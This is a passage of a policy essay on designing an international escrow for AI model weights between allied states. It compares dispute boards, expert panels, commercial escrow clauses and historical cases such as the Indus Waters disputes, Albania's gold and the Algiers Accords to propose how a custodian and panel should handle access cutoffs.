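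The orders in the table that worked required less of states than the others did. Pakistan could keep its prisoner in jail, and Australia only had to leave the documents sealed. The Australian case is the most similar to an escrow because the order covered electronic data and any copies, which Australia could easily have read in secret. Timor-Leste had to rely largely on Australia's word that it would not. A custodian holding encrypted weights could offer better protection if no single person had the whole key.

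Iran's case is the closest to an AI cutoff, because Iran asked the Court to make the United States lift trade restrictions. After 79 days, the Court granted only part of the request. The United States replied that its exemptions already covered the goods in the order, and gave notice that it was ending the 1955 treaty the case was based on. The treaty required a year's notice, so the withdrawal did not stop the case. An escrow treaty should also require at least a year's notice, and withdrawal should not entitle the provider to take back weights it has already deposited.

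## Expert determination and standing panels

Judges and arbitrators would spend much of an AI access case learning how developers run and test models. Engineers already know this, and big construction projects have long relied on engineers to settle disputes while the work goes on. A small panel appointed before any cutoff could probably rule on temporary access within a week. It shouldn't decide whether to release the weights, because that decision also depends on law. The parties may also disagree about which questions are technical and which are legal, as India and Pakistan have for years in their river disputes.

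### Four kinds of decision-maker

In an expert determination, two parties agree to accept a specialist's answer to a defined question, such as the value of a company or the quality of a cargo. The other procedures in this table cover whole disputes.

| Procedure | Who decides | What they decide | How binding it is | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert determination | A specialist in the subject | A defined technical question | Usually final, if the contract says so | Very limited, for example if the expert answered the wrong question |
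| Adjudication | One neutral person, often a specialist | Any dispute the contract allows | Provisionally binding | Full rehearing in arbitration |
| Dispute board | One or three people, ideally appointed when the project starts | Any dispute under the contract | Provisionally binding, and final if nobody objects in time | Full rehearing in arbitration |
| Arbitration | One or more arbitrators, usually lawyers | Any dispute the arbitration clause covers | Final | Setting aside on narrow grounds |

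Only arbitration normally produces an award that foreign courts will enforce under the New York Convention. Weaker enforcement abroad is less of a drawback for an escrow than for a building contract, because the custodian can promise in advance to follow a determination.

### Construction boards

FIDIC, the international federation of consulting engineers, publishes standard contracts for large projects. Under its 2017 editions, the two sides appoint a dispute board near the start of the work, share the cost of its monthly retainer and have it visit the site regularly. When one side refers a dispute, the board has 84 days to decide it unless both sides agree on another period. Both sides must obey the decision at once. If neither gives notice of disagreement within 28 days, the decision becomes final. A side that gives notice can start arbitration after allowing another 28 days for talks,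 and the arbitrators consider the dispute afresh.

A board that received a claim on 13 June 2026 would have had until 5 September to decide it. Those 84 days are reasonable for disputes over delayed tunnels, which can involve thousands of documents, but far too long for a dispute over an AI cutoff.

The duty to obey at once can also be hard to enforce. In November 2008 a board operating under an older FIDIC contract told the Indonesian gas company PGN to pay a contractor $17.3 million. PGN gave notice that it disagreed and did not pay. The contractor went through two arbitrations and several rounds in the Singapore courts. In May 2015 the country's highest court ruled that the contractor could collect the money without waiting for a full rehearing. FIDIC's 2017 contracts let a party go straight to arbitration when the other side disobeys a board.

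### UNCITRAL's adjudication clause

UNCITRAL (2024) offers a faster procedure in its model clause on adjudication. One party describes the dispute and proposes an adjudicator. If the two sides can't agree on one within seven days, either can ask an appointing authority to choose. The adjudicator consults both parties within three days of accepting the job, and the respondent has 14 days from acceptance to answer. The adjudicator must decide within 30 days of acceptance, or 60 at most in exceptional circumstances. The parties must comply with the decision without delay.

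If a party disobeys the determination, the other can start a separate compliance arbitration. The arbitrator decides only whether the party has complied and, if not, orders it to. The award is due 30 days after the arbitrator's appointment, with an absolute limit of 60 days. The arbitrator can't revisit the merits but can refuse to enforce the determination if the adjudicator treated the parties unequally or gave one no reasonable chance to present its case. Full arbitration remains available throughout. The parties can use new arguments and evidence there, and the determination does not bind the tribunal.

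If an adjudicator had accepted on 13 June 2026, the determination would have been due on 13 July, twelve days after Fable 5 came back. Two states would therefore have to shorten the clause's deadline, but its structure suits temporary access. The custodian could start hosting the model as soon as it received the determination, so the beneficiary would need a compliance arbitration only for things the provider alone can do, such as handing over logs.

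The clause is less suitable for releasing the weights. It lets an adjudicator decline a dispute that is too complex or mainly legal, and UNCITRAL adds that relief may be unsuitable if it is irreversible and money can't make up for it, as is true of releasing weights. But a provider would also argue that the adjudicator should decline requests for hosted access because they raise legal questions, so the agreement should require the adjudicator to decide those requests.

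UNCITRAL reports that where adjudication is available, most parties accept the result and do not go on to ordinary arbitration. Most of that experience comes from construction, where both sides want the building finished and mostly argue about money. A government that has cut off an ally for security reasons may be less willing to accept the result. Clifford Chance's *UNCITRAL Specialised Express Dispute Resolution (SPEDR) Model Clause for Adjudication* warns that a party could start an adjudication during an arbitration to distract the other side's lawyers. Limiting each state to one adjudication per cutoff, unless the facts change, would prevent most such distractions.

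The states must also name an appointing authority, because the adjudication clause, unlike UNCITRAL's arbitration rules, has no default.

### Advisers who explain but don't decide

If lawyers make the final decision on the weights, they will need technical help. UNCITRAL's clause on technical advisers allows a tribunal to appoint an independent specialist to attend the proceedings and explain the evidence. An expert appointed by the tribunal instead writes a report giving an opinion on the disputed issue. In an AI case, the adviser might explain why daily testing produces false alarms, while the expert would report whether the developer had substituted a weaker model.

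The tribunal must consult both parties about the adviser's field and duties. The parties can object to the person chosen, and they must have a chance to comment on the adviser's explanations. The adviser may speak to the tribunal privately if the parties later get a summary. The parties need these protections because an explanation can easily decide a case. For example, telling a tribunal of three lawyers that developers "normally" compress models during busy periods comes close to telling them that the provider should win.

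### An engineer decides the Baglihar case

The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 gives Pakistan the use of three western rivers and lets India build hydroelectric plants on them within detailed limits. A joint commission discusses any question first. If it can't agree, certain technical "differences" go to a neutral expert, who must be a highly qualified engineer, and "disputes" go to a court of arbitration, which includes lawyers and engineers.

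Pakistan requested the first neutral expert on 15 January 2005, over the Baglihar dam on the Chenab river. The World Bank appointed Raymond Lafitte, a professor in Lausanne, 115 days later, on 10 May. According to the Embassy of India's *Baglihar Dam cleared by neutral expert* (2007), he held five meetings, visited the site and a hydraulic model of the dam, and consulted a database of about 13,000 other dams. He gave his decision on 12 February 2007, 758 days after the request.

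Part of the decision was plainly about engineering. India had designed the plant to store 37.5 million cubic metres of water to meet peak demand, while Pakistan calculated a limit of 6.22 million. Lafitte allowed 32.56 million. He also called for a slightly lower dam and higher water intakes, but he accepted the large gated outlets that Pakistan had strongly opposed. India announced that Lafitte had cleared the dam. Pakistan's water minister told reporters that Lafitte had found it in violation of the treaty, according to Business Recorder's *Baglihar dam design violates treaty* (2007).

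Lafitte also had to interpret the treaty's requirement of "sound and economical design", which he read as allowing India to use the latest technology. In 2013 a court of arbitration in a case about another dam, Kishenganga, ruled that at new plants India may not lower the reservoir below a set level to flush out sediment, except in an unforeseen emergency. A later court read the treaty more strictly overall, holding that India must follow its limits even where they depart from best engineering practice, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders an Award on Issues of General Interpretation* (2025). But it agreed with India that the storage calculation should account for expected electricity demand.

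If an escrow agreement allowed "reasonable safety measures", the engineers and lawyers on a panel might interpret the exception differently. Engineers would probably look at what other developers do, while lawyers might read the exception narrowly because the agreement exists to protect access.

### Two proceedings about the same dams

India and Pakistan have also argued over who decides whether a question is technical. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award on the Competence of the Court* traces the dispute to 2009, when Pakistan classified three questions about Kishenganga as technical and two as legal. India said that neither an expert nor a court of arbitration was warranted. After Pakistan took the two legal questions to arbitration, India argued that one of them belonged before an expert. The court rejected this argument because India had denied that any difference existed. It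 added that a court of arbitration can also decide technical questions, while an expert can decide only those on the treaty's list.

Pakistan has changed its mind as well. In July 2015 it asked for an expert to examine the designs of Kishenganga and a second plant, Ratle. The following February it withdrew the request, calling the issues "substantially, if not predominantly, legal in nature", and in August it asked for a court of arbitration. India then asked for an expert to answer largely the same questions. Both governments' preferences are easy to understand, since India had done well when an engineer decided the Baglihar dispute, and Pakistan had won an important point from the court in 2013.

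The World Bank, which had to make appointments for both proceedings, paused them in December 2016 and resumed only in 2022. According to Pratap (2026), India holds that unless both sides' commissioners agree, an expert must find that a difference is a dispute before it can go to arbitration. The court rejected India's objections in July 2023. India has never taken part in the court's proceedings, so it has looked for India's views in old correspondence and earlier cases, and has made Pakistan produce historical records.

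India did take part in the expert's case until 2025. That April, after a terrorist attack in Kashmir, it announced it was holding the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance". It then asked the expert, Michel Lino, to suspend the case it had started. He refused in June, reasoning that one party would otherwise control when the proceedings stopped and resumed. India withdrew, and he continued without it, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings* (2026).

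Pakistan asked Lino to seek India's promise to delay some of the concreting at the Ratle dam while he studied the design. He concluded that the treaty gave him no power to require such a promise, so he could only warn that India might have to alter finished work. Pakistan later asked him to decide the most urgent parts of the design first. He refused because the parts depend on one another, and he might discover a mistake in his earlier decisions when he came to the rest.

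Meanwhile the court kept ruling on related matters. In May 2026 it settled what the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026) calls a "further technical question" about storage, a subject Lino was also considering. On 31 August it held that the treaty remained in force, and it barred India from concreting parts of Ratle above certain levels until 90 days after Lino's decision. Ahmed and Saaliq (2026) say in *Hague arbitration panel says India must honor water-sharing treaty with Pakistan* that his decision should come in July 2027. That would be almost eleven years after the two governments made their requests. India rejected both rulings and said they would not affect its projects, according to The Wire's *India Rejects Hague Court of Arbitration's Indus Waters Treaty Award*.

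The August order shows that two bodies can help each other, since the court protected a decision that the expert had no power to protect. But an escrow agreement would do better to give one panel every question about temporary access, whether technical or legal, and the power to make interim orders. The arbitral tribunal would then decide about the weights, and the agreement should state that the tribunal's award replaces the panel's determination. The custodian would never have to decide which body had classified the question correctly.

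### Deciding whether Russia had defaulted

Credit default swaps are contracts that pay out when a borrower defaults. Since 2009 the industry's Determinations Committees have decided whether a default or similar event has occurred, and their answers apply across the market. A full committee has fifteen voting members, ten from banks that deal in the contracts and five from investment firms. A finding of default needs 80% of the votes, or twelve of the fifteen. If the members can't reach that majority, the question goes to three outside reviewers.

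Russia owed about $649 million on two dollar bonds on 4 April 2022. The US Treasury blocked the payment, and Russia paid in roubles instead. On 20 April the committee found a potential failure to pay, which would become a default unless Russia paid properly before a grace period ended on 4 May. Russia sent the dollars just in time but left out about $1.9 million in interest for the delay. On 1 June the committee ruled that the omission was a failure to pay.

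The first ruling is a useful model for an escrow. A panel could quickly find that a potential cutoff had occurred and give the provider a few days to restore service. The second is more of a warning, because the missing interest was only about 0.3% of the original debt. A strict rule makes decisions easier, but no provider would want to lose its weights over such a small shortfall. Payment was also slow despite the fast ruling. American sanctions delayed the auction that sets the payout, and it took place only on 12 September.

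Critics object that the committees' members may own the contracts they vote on, so a bank or fund can gain or lose money through its own vote. Defenders usually reply that these firms understand the market and that the 80% rule limits any one firm's influence. In 2024 the law firm Linklaters, which the derivatives association ISDA had hired to review the system, recommended adding independent members.

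An escrow panel would have similar conflicts if its engineers owned shares in the developer or one of its rivals. The 80% rule would not solve this on a small panel, because with five members it would require four votes, and two members sympathetic to the provider could block any decision. A simple majority is better for decisions on temporary access if the members are independent.

### Rulings within 24 hours

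The Court of Arbitration for Sport has run a temporary division at the Olympic Games since 1996. Its arbitrators are on call during the Games and must decide within 24 hours of an application, though the division's president can extend the deadline.

On 12 February 2026, at the Winter Games in Italy, officials barred the Ukrainian skeleton racer Vladyslav Heraskevych from competing because he insisted on wearing a helmet with pictures of Ukrainian athletes killed in the war. He appealed to the Olympic division, where a single arbitrator rejected his case the next day. Nobody disputed what the helmet showed, so the arbitrator only had to decide whether the rules on athletes' expression justified the ban. Even so, the ruling came too late for him to have raced in the first two of the four runs.

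A standing panel could rule on a total shutdown within a week, even if the provider gets three working days to answer. The Olympic rules also let arbitrators grant temporary relief and send the rest of a dispute to the court's ordinary procedure. An escrow panel could likewise grant temporary hosted access if early tests for a suspected substitution look convincing, and leave the full statistical argument to the tribunal.

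### What engineers can decide

The elements of a cutoff claim divide fairly well between the two professions:

| Question | Engineers | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| What access did the provider promise? | Explain technical terms | Interpret the agreement |
| Did the service fall short? | Decide from tests and logs | Check that both sides could answer the evidence |
| Did the shortfall outlast the grace period? | Establish when it began and ended | Decide whether a brief return of service restarts the period |
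| Was the provider state responsible? | Trace the change to an instruction or a fault | Decide whether the instruction counts as an official measure |
| Was the change legitimate? | Judge whether the flaw was real and the fix addressed it | Decide whether the agreement allows such a fix |

Legitimate changes would be the hardest to assess. In the June 2026 case, engineers could have tested whether Fable 5's reported flaw gave attackers anything they couldn't get from other models, but they had no special competence to decide how much risk a government must tolerate before it may cut off an ally. If the agreement doesn't set that threshold, setting it is a legal and political judgment, even when test results inform it.

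A workable panel would have two engineers and a lawyer as chair. The engineers would decide technical questions, and the chair would decide legal ones and break ties between the engineers. The chair would also have the final say on whether a question is technical or legal, so that neither state could stop the case by disputing the classification. This gives one lawyer a lot of power, but the panel could grant only temporary access, and the arbitral tribunal could reverse its decision.

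### Choosing, paying and informing the panel

Neither state should have its own representative on the panel. The two governments could agree on a list of perhaps six engineers and three lawyers, from which the appointing authority would pick the members and their substitutes. Staggered four-year terms would keep the panel from losing all its experience at once. Engineers may need replacing sooner, since someone who left an AI company three years ago may not know how it runs its current models.

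Many of the best-qualified people will have worked for a developer, and excluding all of them would leave a weak panel. A better rule would require members to sell their shares in AI companies, disclose other ties every year, and stay out of the provider's and beneficiary's AI industries for two years after leaving the panel. Anyone who still holds stock options they can't sell should not serve.

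UNCITRAL notes that a party that does not want an adjudicator may also refuse to agree on the fee, and suggests that the appointing authority could set it. The states should pay a year's retainers in advance into an account that neither controls, with extra for days spent on a claim. At an illustrative $10,000 a month each, three members would cost $360,000 a year, which is very little compared with the cost of running a frontier model. The retainer should be the same whether or not there are disputes, so that members have no financial reason to encourage them.

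In return, members should stay familiar with the service. They could watch the technical adviser record the baseline, receive monthly test results and notices of model changes, and practise with a simulated cutoff once a year. Both governments should see everything the panel sees, apart from any secret file the agreement allows. FIDIC lets the parties jointly ask a board for informal advice. An escrow panel might prevent some disputes in the same way, by commenting on a planned safety filter before the developer installs it. The agreement should state, as FIDIC's contracts do, that such advice doesn't bind the panel later. Otherwise a provider could get approval for a harmless description of the filter and rely on that approval after installing something much stricter.

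## What the custodian does while instructions conflict

Even a standing panel would need about a week to rule on a cutoff, and a tribunal deciding about the weights would need at least a month. Until then, the beneficiary state tells the custodian to release the weights and the provider state tells it to hold them. Commercial custodians usually hold, because that is safer for them. Holding also favors whichever side gains from delay, which in an AI cutoff is the provider.

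### Notice, objection and silence

Software escrow contracts have long dealt with this problem. A customer can typically claim the deposited source code if, for instance, the software company stops supporting the program. Law Insider's *Common use of Contrary Instructions Clause in Contracts* reproduces the terms of Iron Mountain, an American escrow agent. The software company can answer a claim with "contrary instructions", a signed statement on its letterhead that the release condition "has not occurred or has been cured". It doesn't have to attach evidence. The agent then notifies both sides of the dispute and keeps the code "without release" until they send joint instructions or finish the agreed dispute procedure.

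Under a contract posted on Law Insider, another agent, DSI, gave the software company ten business days to object, counted from the day it mailed the notice. Suppose an AI escrow had copied this term and an ally had filed its claim on Saturday 13 June 2026. The American side would have had until Monday 29 June to object, since 19 June is a federal holiday, and a one-page objection would have delayed release well beyond that date. The US government withdrew its controls on 30 June.

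In commercial software escrow, the agent normally releases the code if the software company doesn't object in time, because a silent company may well have gone bankrupt. A government that has just cut off an ally will almost certainly object if it receives the notice, so silence would usually mean that the notice never arrived. The states should therefore count the objection period from delivery to a named office in the provider's capital. If the provider doesn't respond, the custodian should grant only hosted access, and the tribunal should decide whether to release the weights.

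Many contracts also free the agent from acting on one party's word. Under a clause in Law Insider's *Operation of Escrow Amount Sample Clauses*, the agent can ignore a payment instruction unless both parties have signed it. If a dispute leaves the agent unsure of its duties, a form from the title insurer Chicago Title lets it "continue to hold said funds" until it receives a joint order or a court order.

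A clause in Law Insider's *Common use of Disagreements Clause in Contracts* lets an escrow agent wait for a "final non-appealable" court order or arbitration decision. In an AI escrow, a custodian with this clause could ignore an emergency arbitrator's order or a panel's determination, because neither is final. It might also hold the weights while a court considered setting aside an arbitration award. The states should instead list each ruling that the custodian must follow and what it must do in response.

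A clause on Law Insider lets the escrow agent obey a court order "without any obligation to determine such court's jurisdiction". With that wording, a court in the provider state could end the dispute by ordering the custodian to send the weights back. The agreement should also require the custodian to keep holding the weights if the contract expires or someone stops paying the custodian's fees, because otherwise the provider could win by not renewing.

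### When agents release too early or hold too long

The bank AIB lent £3.3 million against a house on condition that its solicitors first cleared an older mortgage. The solicitors released the money but left £309,000 of that mortgage unpaid. When the borrowers defaulted, AIB claimed about £2.5 million from the solicitors. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court awarded it about £274,000, because the bank would have lost the rest even if the solicitors had followed its instructions.

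By the same reasoning, a custodian that released the weights before a ruling might owe little if the tribunal later upheld the claim, but if the tribunal rejected it, the developer's loss could exceed what the custodian could pay. No commercial custodian would take that risk voluntarily, so if an agreement leaves release to the custodian's judgment, the custodian will keep the weights until the tribunal rules.

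An honest agent can be liable too. The law firm Mishcon de Reya paid out a client's £1.1 million for a London house whose supposed seller was an impostor. The courts found that the firm had acted honestly and reasonably but still made it bear the loss. A custodian will therefore want to know exactly whose signature or digital key counts as an instruction from each state.

During a strike by British steelworkers in 1980, British Rail refused to let the company Howard E. Perry collect its steel from British Rail depots, because it feared its own staff would strike in sympathy. The High Court ruled that British Rail could not keep the steel indefinitely for that reason and ordered it to let the company in. Damages would have been poor compensation when steel was so hard to buy. Once a tribunal had ruled for release, a custodian that kept the weights because of the provider's threats would be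 in a similar position. Before the ruling, it would have a much better excuse than British Rail did, because the right to the weights would still be in dispute, whereas nobody had disputed who owned the steel.

### Asking a court to choose

A custodian can also ask a court to decide between the claimants, a procedure that American lawyers call interpleader. The custodian says it has no claim of its own, usually hands the asset to the court, and leaves the claimants to argue. For example, a closing agent's terms published by the City of Everett, Washington, allow the agent to deposit money and documents in the court's registry and "ask the court to determine the rights of the parties".

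Interpleader works badly when one claimant is a state. The broker Merrill Lynch held an account that had belonged to the former Philippine president Ferdinand Marcos, and both the Philippine government and thousands of victims of his regime claimed the money. The US Justice Department's *Estate of Roxas v. Pimentel* records that Merrill Lynch started an interpleader case on 14 September 2000 and deposited $35 million with the court. The Philippines claimed state immunity, and in June 2008 the US Supreme Court held that the case could not continue without the Philippines. That August, almost eight years after the case began, the Ninth Circuit ordered the lower court to dismiss it (*Merrill Lynch v. ENC Corp*, 2008), leaving ownership of the money undecided.

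The provider and the beneficiary could waive their immunity in advance, but a national court would still be poorly equipped to hold model weights. The standard deposit order of the US District Court for the District of Delaware is designed for a cheque, with a blank for the amount. A court clerk can't guard a frontier model, so the custodian would have to keep storing it for the court.

A disputed asset can stay with its custodian even after a court decides whose instructions count, as Venezuela's gold in London did. IntelliNews' *Venezuela's Bank of England gold to be routed through US Treasury accounts* (2026) reports that the Bank of England declined a withdrawal request in 2018. Nicolás Maduro and Juan Guaidó later both claimed to be president, and each appointed a board to run the central bank that owned the gold. The England and Wales High Court's *Deutsche Bank AG London Branch v Central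 Bank of Venezuela* (2022) recounts that the Bank of England asked a court "upon whose instructions" it could act. The court ruled for Guaidó's board in July 2022, but the gold remained at the Bank of England.

In August 2026 Venezuela's interim government and opposition agreed to seek the gold's return together to pay for recovery from two earthquakes, according to Central Banking's *Venezuela seeks gold return from BoE for earthquake recovery*. London still held 31 tonnes. Martinez (2026), in *Venezuela Gold Doubles in Value in London*, put its value at roughly $4 billion, about twice the court's 2022 figure. The owner at least has a more valuable asset to recover, whereas an AI model deposited in 2018 would be almost worthless today.

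### Who gains from each default

Vaquill AI's *Source Code Escrow* lists three ways to handle release in software contracts and treats a short objection period as the usual compromise. The table compares them with a fourth option, in which the custodian keeps the weights but lets the beneficiary use the model on the custodian's computers.

| Default rule | Provider that really cut off access | Beneficiary that makes a false claim |
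|---|---|---|
| Release only with the provider's consent | Refuses and keeps the weights locked away | Gets nothing |
| Release unless the provider objects in time | Sends an objection and delays the case | Gets the weights only if the provider misses the deadline |
| Release on the beneficiary's word, objections afterwards | Can't prevent the release | Gets the weights permanently |
| Hold the weights and host the model | Gains much less from delay | Gets temporary use |

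The threshold for releasing the weights can be adapted to hosting by measuring both harms per day. Let *p* again be the probability that the claim is sound, *h* the daily harm from denying access to a beneficiary entitled to it, and *w* the daily harm from hosting the model for one that is not. Over the *T* days before a ruling, the two harms are *h* × *T* and *w* × *T*, so hosting does less harm when

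*p* > *w* / (*w* + *h*)

*T* cancels out, so the better default for hosted access is the same whether the ruling takes a week or a year. For the weights, the length of the dispute does matter, since the harm from refusing them keeps growing. If a day of undeserved hosting did a third as much harm as a day of wrongful denial, the custodian should host the model whenever the claim has more than a 25% chance of being sound. This assumes that harm builds up at a constant rate, which is only roughly true. A state might find the worst flaws in its own networks in the first week and have less use for the model after that.

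The default also affects *p*. If a beneficiary could start hosted access just by asking, it would bring weaker claims, and fewer would be sound. The states could limit this by making hosting automatic only after the service has failed to answer independent probes for, say, 72 hours. The custodian can check that without judging the dispute. Claims of slow service or a substituted model would have to wait for the panel.

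The provider should also have to do more than send a letter to object. It could be required to name the parts of the claim it denies and hand over the developer's logs for the disputed days. If it admits the shutdown and denies only that an official ordered it, the case is shorter because only the order is in dispute.

### Albania's gold

Britain, France and the United States held gold that several states claimed, and they did not deliver it until the 1990s. German forces had taken the gold, about 2,339 kilograms, from Rome in 1943. It came from the National Bank of Albania, in which the Italian government owned most of the shares. After the war the three governments pooled the looted gold that the Allies had recovered and set up a commission to distribute it. Albania and Italy both claimed the gold from Rome, and the commission decided it could not choose between them.

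The three governments' agreement, printed in the UK Treaty Series' *Looted Gold* (1951), was well drafted in several ways. The governments asked the President of the ICJ to appoint an arbitrator, limited the question to whether the gold had belonged to Albania, Italy or neither, and promised to accept the answer. A government that did not respond to the arbitrator's invitation within 30 days would lose its right to submit evidence.

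They also agreed that if the arbitrator decided for Albania, the gold would go by default to Britain, because Albania had not paid the £843,947 that the ICJ had awarded over the warships damaged in the Corfu Channel. Albania or Italy could stop this by applying to the ICJ within 90 days.

On 20 February 1953 the arbitrator decided for Albania. Albania did not apply to the Court, but Italy did on 19 May, two days before the deadline. Italy wanted the gold as compensation for Albania's confiscation of the bank's assets under a 1945 law. It then questioned whether the Court could hear its claim. Britain argued that this amounted to withdrawing the application, so Britain should get the gold by default.

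In the International Court of Justice's *Case of the Monetary Gold Removed from Rome in 1943* (1954), the judges rejected the British argument but unanimously refused to decide Italy's claim, because they would first have had to rule, without Albania's consent, on whether Albania had broken international law. They answered arguments that Albania could have asked to join the case, and that a judgment would bind only the states taking part, by saying that Albania's interests would "form the very subject-matter of the decision". By thirteen votes to one, they also declined to say whether Italy's claim ranked ahead of Britain's.

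The 1951 agreement had no rule for this outcome. Italy had applied in time, so the default did not clearly apply, and the Court had not decided who should get the gold. A British minister explained in Hansard (1984), the record of Parliament, that the commission could act only if all three governments agreed. France opposed distribution even though Britain was willing to divide the gold, according to the catalogue entry for a Foreign Office file on History Commons. In Hansard (1990), another minister said that Britain would agree to release the gold only once Albania had paid.

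Albania and Britain settled in May 1992, after the end of communist rule. The US State Department cable *British and Albanians Agree on Gold and Claims Settlement* (1992) reports that the British negotiator wrote down a figure of $2 million and his Albanian counterpart accepted at once. In return, Britain approved the delivery of about 1,574 kilograms of gold. That was less than the Germans had taken, because the pool covered only about 65% of the claims the commission had recognised, according to the US State Department's *Tripartite Gold Commission (TGC)* (1997). France and the United States still had to consent, and the United States also had its own claims to settle. Albania received its main payment on 29 October 1996, more than 43 years after the arbitrator's decision.

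Britain was both a holder of the gold and a claimant, and its veto let it block the gold's release to Albania until Britain was paid. The custodian in an AI escrow should have no claim on either state, and a committee of governments that can act only unanimously would be a poor choice.

The Court stopped because Albania had never consented. A provider state that has signed an arbitration clause has already consented, so it could not stop a case on that ground, even if it refused to take part, as China did in the South China Sea case.

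An order from a third state could still keep the tribunal from deciding. Suppose France promises access to a model that a French company runs under licence from an American developer, and an order from Washington forces the company to stop providing it. If release depended on whether that order was lawful, the tribunal would have to judge the United States in its absence. A PCA tribunal declined to do something similar in 2001, in a case about Hawaii. The agreement could avoid this by making a cutoff order a trigger for release if it comes from any government except the beneficiary's own. The tribunal would then have to find only that the order existed and had stopped the service. The agreement also needs a second forum in case the first one refuses to decide.

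### How domain-name registrars handle it

Registrars, the companies that register internet domain names, often face competing claims to a name from its holder and a trademark owner. The holder's contract with the registrar sends most such disputes to a panel under rules from ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain-name system. The registrar takes no part in the case and is not liable for the panel's decision. A typical registrar locks the name when it learns of the complaint and unlocks it if the complaint fails, according to 10Corp's *Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy*.

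If the panel orders a transfer, the registrar's default changes from holding the domain name to releasing it. Under the rules reprinted in ICANN's *Draft Updates to Implement EPDP Curative Rights Recommendations* (2026), the registrar waits ten business days and then carries out the decision, unless the holder sends official proof, such as a stamped court filing, that it has sued the trademark owner in a place the rules allow. If the holder does so, the registrar does nothing until the two sides settle, the lawsuit ends without a ruling for the holder, or the court rules that the holder has no right to the name.

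This is a better model for an escrow than the software contracts, because an unsupported letter can't stop a transfer that a panel has ordered, though a lawsuit still can. Suing over a domain name often costs more than the name is worth, but a government could easily afford to sue over a frontier model. Filing a new case should therefore delay only the release of the weights, and any hosted access should continue. Registrars can also accept more risk of error than the custodian can, since a later ruling can return a domain name to its former holder.

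The 2026 draft is closer to a dispute between states because it covers complaints from intergovernmental organisations, which often have immunity from national courts. A holder that lost to one of them could stop the transfer by starting arbitration instead of a lawsuit. The arbitrators would hear the dispute afresh, and the registrar would have five business days to carry out their decision.

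## The Iran–United States escrow and security account

The Algiers Accords, which ended the Iran hostage crisis in January 1981, used escrow twice. One escrow held about $8 billion of Iranian assets until 52 American hostages had left Iran, and the other held up to $1 billion to pay Americans who won claims against Iran. Both paid out, even though the two governments had broken off relations and relied on Algeria to carry their messages. But the United States, the depositor in the hostage escrow, wanted the trigger to occur, whereas an AI provider would be trying to show that it had not.

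### Who could release the money

Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979, and ten days later President Jimmy Carter froze Iran's government assets. By January 1981 the two sides had largely agreed to exchange the embassy hostages for the frozen assets, but each wanted the other to go first. Carter said he would release the money after the hostages were out. Iran's chief negotiator, Behzad Nabavi, said the hostages would leave once Algeria had verified that the money was in a third country. *The Iran Hostage Crisis* (1981), a Congressional Research Service chronology compiled from unverified news reports, includes both statements. Escrow made the two positions compatible because the United States could give up control of the money before the hostages left, and Iran could gain control afterwards.

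The main declaration, reprinted in *Notawisseling tussen de Regering van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden en de Regering* (Tractatenblad, the Dutch treaty series, 1981), divided the work among three bodies. Algeria's government would certify that the 52 hostages had "safely departed from Iran". Algeria's central bank was the escrow agent. A foreign central bank, which turned out to be the Bank of England, held the assets in an account in the Algerian central bank's name. Once the certificate arrived, the Algerian central bank had to instruct the Bank of England to transfer all the assets immediately. The declaration gave the Algerian central bank no right to ask for proof or wait for Washington or Tehran to agree.

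Algeria's certificate covered a precise fact, that the 52 people covered by the agreement had left Iran. Iran was holding three other Americans that day, including the freelance journalist Cynthia Dwyer, whom it had arrested for spying, but Algeria could still certify the departure because the agreement didn't include them. A promise to free "the American detainees" would have invited an argument about those three just as the hostages were being released. Algeria also had first-hand evidence, since its doctors examined the hostages, its ambassador went to the airport and its airliners flew them out. Whoever certifies an AI cutoff should likewise have run the probes of the service themselves, so that they don't have to rely on either state's account.

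Until Algeria issued its certificate, either government could withdraw on 72 hours' notice. If the United States gave notice and the hostages left within the 72 hours, Iran would still get the money. If they had not left by then, or if Iran was the one withdrawing, the money would go back to the United States. This kept Washington from canceling the deal while the hostages were boarding, and kept Iran from tying up the money indefinitely by stalling. The short notice period suited an exchange that both sides expected to finish within days. In an AI escrow with a similar clause, a provider planning a cutoff could give notice first and recover the weights before the beneficiary had grounds to claim them.

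### The last hours

The Congressional Research Service chronology gives these times, all in Washington time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 January, about 4 a.m. | The American negotiator, Warren Christopher, signs in Algiers |
| About 10 a.m. | Reports emerge that the Bank of England lacks a certificate from Iran's central bank |
| 4:50 p.m. | Reports emerge that Iran objects to a "surprise appendix" |
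| 20 January, 7 a.m. | Algeria announces that all the money is in the correct accounts |
| 9:30 a.m. | A London news agency reports the Bank of England's confirmation |
| Noon | Ronald Reagan succeeds Carter as president |
| About 12:25 p.m. | The hostages' plane takes off from Tehran |
| 1:58 p.m. | The plane leaves Iranian airspace |

Only after the hostages had left could Algeria certify their departure and the Bank of England distribute the money.

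Funding the escrow took about 27 hours from the signing and ran into trouble over a missing certificate and an 11-page appendix. According to one report, the certificate was in London but unsigned. Other accounts differed on whether the Iranian official there lacked the authority to sign it or was refusing to. The appendix concerned Iran's claims to assets beyond the $8 billion. Iran accused American banks of adding it at the last minute, while the bankers said that Iran's representatives had already accepted it in London. Algerian diplomats reportedly persuaded Tehran that it was neither new nor harmful.

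These delays would have been much longer if the Americans had waited for the signing before moving anything. Time magazine reported that the previous Friday, officials had relabelled some 4,000 gold bars in Manhattan as the Bank of England's property. In return, the Bank made the same amount of gold available for Iran in London, so nobody had to ship any. Two states setting up an AI escrow have far more time to prepare, and should have the custodian check each official's signature or digital key every year.

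Carter also removed the legal obstacles in advance. American creditors had persuaded courts to freeze some of the Iranian assets. His message to Congress, in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Iran* (1981), explains that his orders cancelled the creditors' rights over the assets and barred new ones. The orders also made banks reverse any deductions they had taken from Iran's overseas deposits to cover its debts. Another order, available from OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, authorised an escrow that would pay Iran once Algeria had issued its certificate. An AI provider should similarly grant any export licence for the weights when it deposits them, covering both the transfer to the custodian and a later release to the beneficiary. Otherwise the custodian could face penalties under the provider's law for obeying a valid award for release.

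### Money left over

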